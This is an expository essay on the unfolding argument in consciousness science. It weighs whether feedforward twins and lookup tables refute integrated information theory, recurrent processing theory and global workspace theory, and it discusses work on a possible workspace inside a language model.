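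Usher and colleagues compare the experiences of other people to atoms, which physicists accepted although Ernst Mach objected that nobody could observe them. Like the philosopher Imre Lakatos, they judge a theory by whether the research built on it makes progress, and they don't require every statement to be verifiable. The comparison works well for human experience. It works less well for the claim that the twin has no experiences, because atoms explained many observations, whereas every observation of the twin would be the same if the claim were false.

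Kleiner and Hoel don't think that appealing to Lakatos can rescue the theories. In their view, a research program is degenerating if every successful test is matched by a possible counterexample. This argument counts systems that nobody has built as counterexamples, so it is no stronger than the assumption that such systems can refute a theory.

The dispute has gone beyond the original authors. Albantakis lists *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) among the works that question whether strong IIT is testable. Doerig and Herzog were among the signatories of that paper.

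### Twins and zombies

Oizumi and colleagues called their feedforward network a zombie, but the unfolding argument differs from the philosophical zombie argument. In the philosophical argument, we imagine a being that no observation can distinguish from a person. It shouts "ouch" and pulls its hand away from a hot stove, but it feels no pain. If such a being is possible, performing the right functions is not enough for consciousness.

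According to Doerig and colleagues, the zombie argument threatens every physical account of consciousness, including functionalism, while the unfolding argument threatens only causal structure theories. They think their argument even favors functionalism, since unfolding a network changes its structure but not its function. They also point out that one can answer the zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible, as Daniel Dennett does. Nobody can deny that feedforward twins are possible, because their existence is a mathematical fact, at least up to a horizon.

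The mathematics shows that the twin exists, but not that it lacks experience. The zombie argument starts from the assumption that the being feels nothing. In the unfolding argument, only the defender of RPT or IIT claims that the twin feels nothing, and Doerig and colleagues count this claim against the theory. A functionalist has to deny that the twin is a zombie, but neither side can prove its view by experiment.

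### Does experience affect what people say?

The comparison with zombies leads back to Herzog and colleagues' charge that IIT undermines the introspection it starts from, because on IIT consciousness makes no difference to what anyone says. They call this "dissociative epiphenomenalism", after the view that the brain produces experience but experience causes nothing. In a passage that Michel quotes, they describe a robot that, according to IIT, always smells coffee because of its wiring, whatever it does or says. Another robot always reports smelling coffee while its experiences keep changing. If IIT is true, we could all be like the first robot, and our agreement that we aren't would be no evidence against this.

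Michel thinks the problem extends beyond reports, since a twin shares everything about us that depends on function, not just our words. Belief and certainty are functional states too. So according to IIT, a creature could be in terrible pain while wanting above all to stay in it and being convinced that it felt wonderful.

Michel's main example is Unfolded-Tononi, a feedforward being with all of Tononi's functional states. Unfolded-Tononi is completely certain that his own experience exists, and he builds IIT on this certainty. Then he examines his brain, finds no loops and concludes that he has never had an experience. IIT starts from the axiom that each of us can be immediately and absolutely sure that our own experience exists. But if IIT is true, someone can be just as sure and be wrong, so people would have to check how their brains are wired to know that they are conscious. Michel concludes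 that if IIT is true, it is false. He notes that Murray Shanahan had earlier made a very similar argument.

In another example, a machine randomly either unfolds a person's brain or leaves it unchanged. Whoever comes out has the same beliefs in both cases. Michel argues that the person therefore can't know whether they are conscious.

As with the recorded groan, a defender of IIT can answer that the twin shows only that a different mechanism could have produced the same words. IIT also allows experience to help produce people's reports. It holds that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex, and in a human brain the units of that complex help produce the person's reports.

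The coffee robot is a harder case, because its experience could help produce its reports even if the reports don't describe that experience. In response to a related problem, Albantakis says that first-person experience validates the reports of healthy adults, and that a system that replaced one of them would lack this validation. On this view, Unfolded-Tononi's mistake doesn't threaten our knowledge that we are conscious, just as a dreamer's conviction of being awake doesn't threaten our knowledge that we are awake.

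This answer protects the axiom for anyone who has experiences, but it doesn't protect the method IIT's advocates used to arrive at their axioms, which Albantakis describes as introspection and reasoning about experience. Unfolded-Tononi reasons exactly as Tononi does, and whatever part of introspection shapes a person's beliefs works the same way in him. He therefore arrives at the same axioms, although they are false of him. To trust the method in our own case, we have to assume that human introspection describes experience correctly, and we can't use the method itself to show that it does.

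## Deciding which theories the argument reaches

To decide whether the unfolding argument applies to a theory of consciousness, it is better to ask what the theory says consciousness requires than whether it mentions feedback, since nearly every theory does. The theory may require loops themselves, a function that loops usually perform, or only certain behavior.

Two imaginary systems help show which theories the argument reaches. Both behave exactly as a certain person does for the length of an experiment. One is a twin made by unrolling the person's brain. The other is a lookup table, which stores the person's answer to every possible sequence of inputs and does nothing except find the right entry.

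| What the theory requires | Is the unrolled twin conscious? | Is the lookup table conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Loops as such | No | No |
| A function that loops usually perform | Yes | Only if finding an entry counts as performing the function |
| Only certain behavior | Yes | Yes |

Doerig and colleagues target theories that require loops in themselves. The twin is not a problem for theories that require a function instead, but the lookup table may be.

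### Integrated information and the global workspace

The unfolding argument clearly reaches IIT, which requires loops because Φ is always zero without them. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) includes a table in which advocates of five theories describe their own theories under the same headings. The IIT entry under "key computational feature" is "None", because on this theory an experience is a cause-effect structure and not a computation, a function or a process.

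According to global workspace theory, the brain's many specialized processes, such as recognizing faces and parsing sentences, mostly run separately and without consciousness. Information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and makes it available to all these processes at once.

In the same table, Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who has worked on the theory since the 1990s, describes it as functionalist. But in his account of the brain, the workspace consists of neurons with long connections that excite one another and send signals back to the sensory areas. Whether the theory needs these loops depends on whether something without them could do the same job.

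Doerig and colleagues sketch a global workspace architecture made entirely of feedforward networks. Two of the networks each process signals from a different sense and pass the results to the workspace. The workspace is another feedforward network, in which each layer copies its contents to the next, so the information stays available over time. Other processes, such as speech and memory, are also feedforward networks, and each can read from any layer of the workspace.

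Suppose the senses deliver a left-pointing arrow and a high tone. A speech network can read layer 3 and produce the word "left", while a memory network reads layer 8 and stores both the arrow and the tone. No signal returns to an earlier layer. Folding the layers back into a single layer with a loop gives an ordinary recurrent workspace with the same function.

This workspace can hold information only until activity reaches its last layer. With one layer per millisecond, keeping a phone number in mind for ten seconds takes 10,000 layers. It also copies whatever arrives, whereas Dehaene's workspace selects one content and amplifies it. In brains, when a stimulus is strong enough, activity suddenly builds on itself and spreads widely, which Dehaene calls ignition. Activity from a weaker stimulus dies away.

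A feedforward network can do something similar. Let x, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of a signal, and let each layer replace x with 3x² − 2x³. The table shows what happens to two signals that start out almost equally strong:

| Layer | Stronger signal | Weaker signal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
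| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

After five layers, one signal is almost fully on and the other almost off. Each layer drives the next, whereas in a brain the same neurons increase one another's activity. Feedback from the workspace to the sensory areas can go forward in the same way, to a later copy of those areas.

Artificial networks provide an actual example. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses a discovery by researchers at the AI company Anthropic about its language model, Claude. For each word the model produces, signals pass through its layers in only one direction. In the middle layers, the researchers found a small set of representations that many other parts of the network read from and write to. When they changed the representation for "Spanish" to "French" while the model was processing a Spanish text, the model named the language as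 French but went on writing in Spanish. The change affected reports and reasoning but not routine prediction, as one would expect of a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache see this as a close analog of the human workspace. They count the lack of self-sustaining loops as a key difference, but suggest that successive layers could mimic how the human workspace changes over time. The model also has some looping, since each new word depends on the words it has already produced.

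Their definition of conscious processing, however, mentions only the selection of information and its broadcast to other processes. In this form, global workspace theory requires a function that loops usually perform, so it implies that the unrolled twin of a conscious person would be conscious. Doerig and colleagues add in a footnote that the theory would become a target of the argument if it required recurrence itself. One such version would hold that broadcast information is conscious only while the same neurons keep one another active.

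### Sorting other theories

Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious when the brain represents itself as having that perception. A feedforward network could contain such a representation, so by this test these theories require a function. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) reviewed 13 theories and put only IIT and RPT in the class that the unfolding argument challenges. They asked advocates of these theories to explain how experiments could support or refute them, but did not suggest discarding a theory for failing one of their criteria.

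Their sorting also shows how much depends on interpretation. By 2020 they had put Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, a target of the 2018 talk, in the same class as workspace theory, among computational theories that usually withstand the unfolding argument. Rodolfo Llinás's theory, which links consciousness to loops between the thalamus and the cortex, is in neither class. They mainly ask what those loops do that matters, because a creature without a thalamus might do the same thing in another way. The theory can't be assigned to a row of the test until its advocates answer.

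Workspace theory requires only a function, so two neurons connected to a tiny workspace already satisfy its conditions, as Doerig and colleagues point out. Its advocates don't usually call such a network conscious. To exclude it, they would have to add a condition, and if that condition concerned wiring, the unfolding argument could apply to the theory after all.

### Two readings of recurrent processing theory

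RPT is harder to place because its advocates describe it in both ways. Doerig and colleagues use the strict reading, taken from a 2006 paper by Lamme, in which RPT requires loops as such. But the 2025 table lists RPT as functionalism "with structural implementation", with a note that the relevant functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". If loops only happen to perform functions such as grouping and inference, a feedforward device that performed the same functions would also see.

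The readings use different definitions of recurrence. It can be a feature of the algorithm, meaning that later processing revises the results of earlier processing, or a feature of the physical causal structure, meaning that signals return to the neurons that sent them.

The figure-ground signal in Lamme's monkeys is an example. In an unrolled twin of a monkey's visual system, one unit holds a V1 neuron's first response to a line and another holds its later response. The later unit receives signals from copies of the higher visual areas, which have already located the figure, so it is more active when the line belongs to the figure, just as in the monkey. Somebody who recorded from the right copies would find the whole figure-ground signal in a network with no loops.

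On the algorithmic reading, the twin performs recurrent processing and sees the figure. Under RPT, the brain and the twin then have the same experience, so the unfolding argument does not apply. On the physical reading, the twin sees nothing, and the dilemma applies.

*From cacophony to hierarchy*, published in September 2026, provides a vocabulary for this distinction by describing systems at five levels: behavior, computations, intrinsic causal structure, organization as a living body, and relation to the environment. Two systems that match at one level also match at the broader levels before it, but not necessarily at later ones. The brain and its unrolled twin match in behavior and computation but differ in causal structure. The lookup table matches the brain only in behavior.

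So the unfolding argument applies to RPT if the critical level is causal structure, but not if it is computation. Calling RPT "functionalist" doesn't settle which level is critical, because the paper treats all five levels, including causal structure, as levels of functional description.

The algorithmic reading protects RPT from the twin, but it changes what the theory is about. The same entry in the 2025 table also lists recurrent processing as sufficient for experience. But if experience depends on grouping and inference, recurrent activity that groups nothing should not be enough. Lamme would also have to define grouping and inference precisely enough to say which feedforward networks perform them, since he already holds that the first feedforward sweep through the visual cortex can recognize a face without consciousness.

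### The same argument against functionalism

The argument should apply to functionalist theories too, although they are exempted on the grounds that the unrolled twin keeps the brain's computations. P2 guarantees only a twin with the same input-output function, and the rest of the argument concerns only what that twin does and reports. The lookup table satisfies P1, P3 and P4 just as well as the unrolled twin does. If the evidence about consciousness is the same whenever behavior is the same, then nobody can observe whether a system broadcasts information or has loops.

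In 2020, Johannes Kleiner turned this objection into a theorem, proving that the premises of the unfolding argument cause the same problem for almost all theories of consciousness. Suppose that two systems have the same input-output function, but a theory implies that only one is conscious. By the premises, the evidence about both is the same, so the theory faces the dilemma, whether the systems differ in wiring, algorithm or anything else inside them. Only a theory on which consciousness depends solely on the input-output function can avoid the dilemma. Workspace theory doesn't seem to be one, because a person has a workspace and a lookup table of that person's answers apparently has none. Kleiner blamed the ban on brain measurements for this result, not the theories.

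Usher and colleagues make the case with a robot called Blockhead, which Ned Block described in 1981. It talks like an intelligent person because it has a vast list of sensible replies and picks one that fits the conversation. Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior, since two systems can behave alike in every possible situation while only one is intelligent. Functionalists generally accept this, which separates them from behaviorists, for whom behavior is all there is to having a mind.

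Usher and colleagues then propose that many different algorithms can compute any given input-output function. They call this premise P2*, as a counterpart to P2. Blockhead works only for a finite number of inputs, so they add examples without that limit. A program can add 5 to its input, subtract 5 again and continue as before. Using other numbers gives infinitely many programs for the same function. Programs can also sort a list by many different methods and produce the same result.

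The three-unit loop and the five-unit network, for example, compute parity by different methods, and no test of their final answers to strings of four inputs can show which method is being used.

Usher and colleagues conclude that the unfolding argument must contain a mistake. If it were sound, it would also make theories about mental algorithms unscientific, yet psychologists and neuroscientists have learned a great deal about such algorithms by looking beyond behavior.

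Their examples are not equally strong. Adding 5 and subtracting it again does not change a program's workspace, so workspace theory classifies both programs the same way and the pair does not count against it. The objection requires two systems that behave alike but that the theory classifies differently. Blockhead and a person are such a pair, if Blockhead has no workspace.

### The shortest program

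Hoel substitutes programs instead of machines. For any function that a computer can calculate, some program that calculates it is the shortest, even if nobody knows how to find it. Say that a theory attributes consciousness to a system because of the particular program it runs. Someone could replace that program with the shortest one for the same function, and all the system's reports would stay the same. Hoel's theorem then offers two possibilities:

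1. The theory's predictions change. They then conflict with what experimenters infer from the reports, and the theory is false.
2. The predictions never change, whichever program the system started with. They then depend only on the function, and the original program is irrelevant. Hoel calls such a theory trivial, because its predictions and the experimenters' inferences have the same source and can never disagree.

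Hoel applies this to higher-order theories and workspace theory. Other researchers have argued that a neural network design called Perceiver has the properties of a global workspace. Hoel points out that if one replaced a Perceiver network with a lookup table, a network with a single hidden layer or the shortest program, workspace theory would presumably no longer count the system as conscious.

For workspace theory, the lookup table is a more convincing substitute than the shortest program, because nobody knows whether the shortest program that behaves like a person lacks a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of using information flexibly. If so, the shortest program might well contain one.

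The charge of triviality also goes too far, because a theory can depend only on the input-output function and still be testable. An implausible example is the theory that a system is conscious if and only if it can play chess. Playing chess is behavior, so the theory applies equally to every program that computes the same function. But many people who can't play chess report seeing red, and their reports refute the theory. The charge does hold when a theory adopts the experimenters' rule for inferring experience from behavior. Hoel's example is the behaviorist view that to be conscious is to act conscious, which no behavior could contradict.

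### Functionalists or behaviorists?

Herzog and colleagues reply, as Usher and colleagues report, that they are functionalists, not behaviorists, and want to explain consciousness by processes inside the organism. They accept Kleiner's objection for theories that identify consciousness with a particular non-functional process, and think that many existing theories do this. They argue that if a theory defines a workspace by its function, the lookup table has a workspace too. They add that P2 shows that the same input-output function is possible with and without loops, but no theorem shows this for a workspace. A theory might also avoid identifying consciousness with any single process, just as biologists don't identify life with one.

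The objection needs only one pair of systems, though, not a general theorem, and for any experiment of limited length there is a lookup table that matches the person's behaviour. So the reply depends on whether finding an entry in a list amounts to broadcasting. It is hard to see how it could, because broadcasting makes information available to several processes, such as speech, memory and planning, and the lookup table has only one, which searches the list.

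One could define "workspace" broadly enough to cover anything that behaves like a system with a workspace. Usher and colleagues answer that this makes the person and the table equivalent only in outward behavior, so the position becomes a version of behaviorism. The broadened theory would belong in the bottom row of the test, with theories that require only certain behavior.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, defends functionalist theories more systematically against Kleiner and Hoel's general version of the argument, in which a system's internal data change while its reports stay the same. Ganesh replies that such a change counts against a theory only if the theory's new prediction is incompatible with its old one, and that this never happens for a certain class of functionalist theories.

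*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* compares two tollbooth circuits. After seven quarters, the looped circuit holds the bits 100 and the counter circuit holds 111, but both are in the same functional state, in which one more quarter lifts the barrier. Ganesh considers theories whose predictions depend only on functional states, which are defined by how they lead to outputs and to other states. These theories make the same prediction for both circuits, whereas IIT distinguishes them.

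Suppose, for contradiction, that a change to a system preserves all its outputs for every input but makes the theory's prediction incompatible with the original prediction. Because the original and changed systems respond alike to all inputs, every state of one has a counterpart in the other that leads to the same outputs and to matching next states. These counterparts are the same functional state. The theory's prediction depends only on the functional state, so it can't have changed.

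This protects a functionalist theory by making its predictions depend only on what behavior can reveal. Positions in a lookup table also match functional states of a person, because both lead to the same later answers. So a theory in Ganesh's protected class attributes to the table whatever experiences it attributes to the person. Hoel considers this trivial, a "global I/O functionalism" that escapes the argument only by letting its predictions always follow the reports.

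Ganesh answered a related worry about circularity. A tollbooth's barrier is down after three quarters and after four, so its output at one moment doesn't determine its functional state. A theory about the state therefore contains more than the output shows. A thermometer reading also depends on the same molecules whose energy a physicist uses to predict it, and this doesn't make the physics circular. The comparison is fair for a single output. But someone can find out which state the tollbooth is in by adding quarters until the barrier lifts, so the whole input-output function does determine the state.

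Ganesh leans toward placing workspace theory in the protected class. Kleiner had relied on a description of the theory in terms of neural architecture, and Ganesh notes that the same description begins with a more abstract claim, that conscious access is the global availability of information. But even this claim is about parts, because information has to be available to something, such as speech or memory. Ganesh's functional states, such as "one more quarter lifts the barrier", describe the system as a whole without dividing it into parts. Saying that a system broadcasts requires more detail than these states provide, though less than a wiring diagram. The proof doesn't cover theories at that intermediate level, and workspace theory as Dehaene and Naccache describe it seems to be one of them.

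### What would spare functionalism

The argument's four premises don't distinguish the unrolled twin from the lookup table, because both systems match a person in behavior and differ from a person inside. To reach IIT and the strict reading of RPT but not workspace theory, the argument has to add something that separates the two systems.

One candidate premise is that researchers may look inside a system to find out which algorithm it runs, and so whether it broadcasts information. But recordings that showed this would also show whether the system has loops, so the premise would have to rule out using what they show about wiring. Doerig and colleagues could not justify that restriction with P4, since the worry that nobody knows in advance which brain activity goes with consciousness applies equally to broadcasting.

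A more direct approach is to add the premise that systems performing the same computations have the same experiences. The unrolled twin performs a person's computations, so it would be conscious. IIT and the strict reading of RPT would then be false, and the lookup table would not threaten workspace theory. But this premise makes P1, P3 and P4 unnecessary. It is also functionalism, which advocates of IIT reject, so they would have no reason to accept the argument.

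A weaker premise could say only that a system's reports are as good evidence as a person's if the same computations produce them. The twin's reports would then count fully, because at each step its units hold the same values as the person's neurons. The table's reports need not count, because they come from a list. This premise would restore the dilemma for IIT without affecting workspace theory, and it would not assume that the twin is conscious.

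An advocate of IIT could still ask why sharing a person's computations is enough, when sharing their causal structure would make the resemblance closer. If brain structure matters too, as Usher and colleagues hold, the twin's reports are weaker evidence than the dilemma requires.
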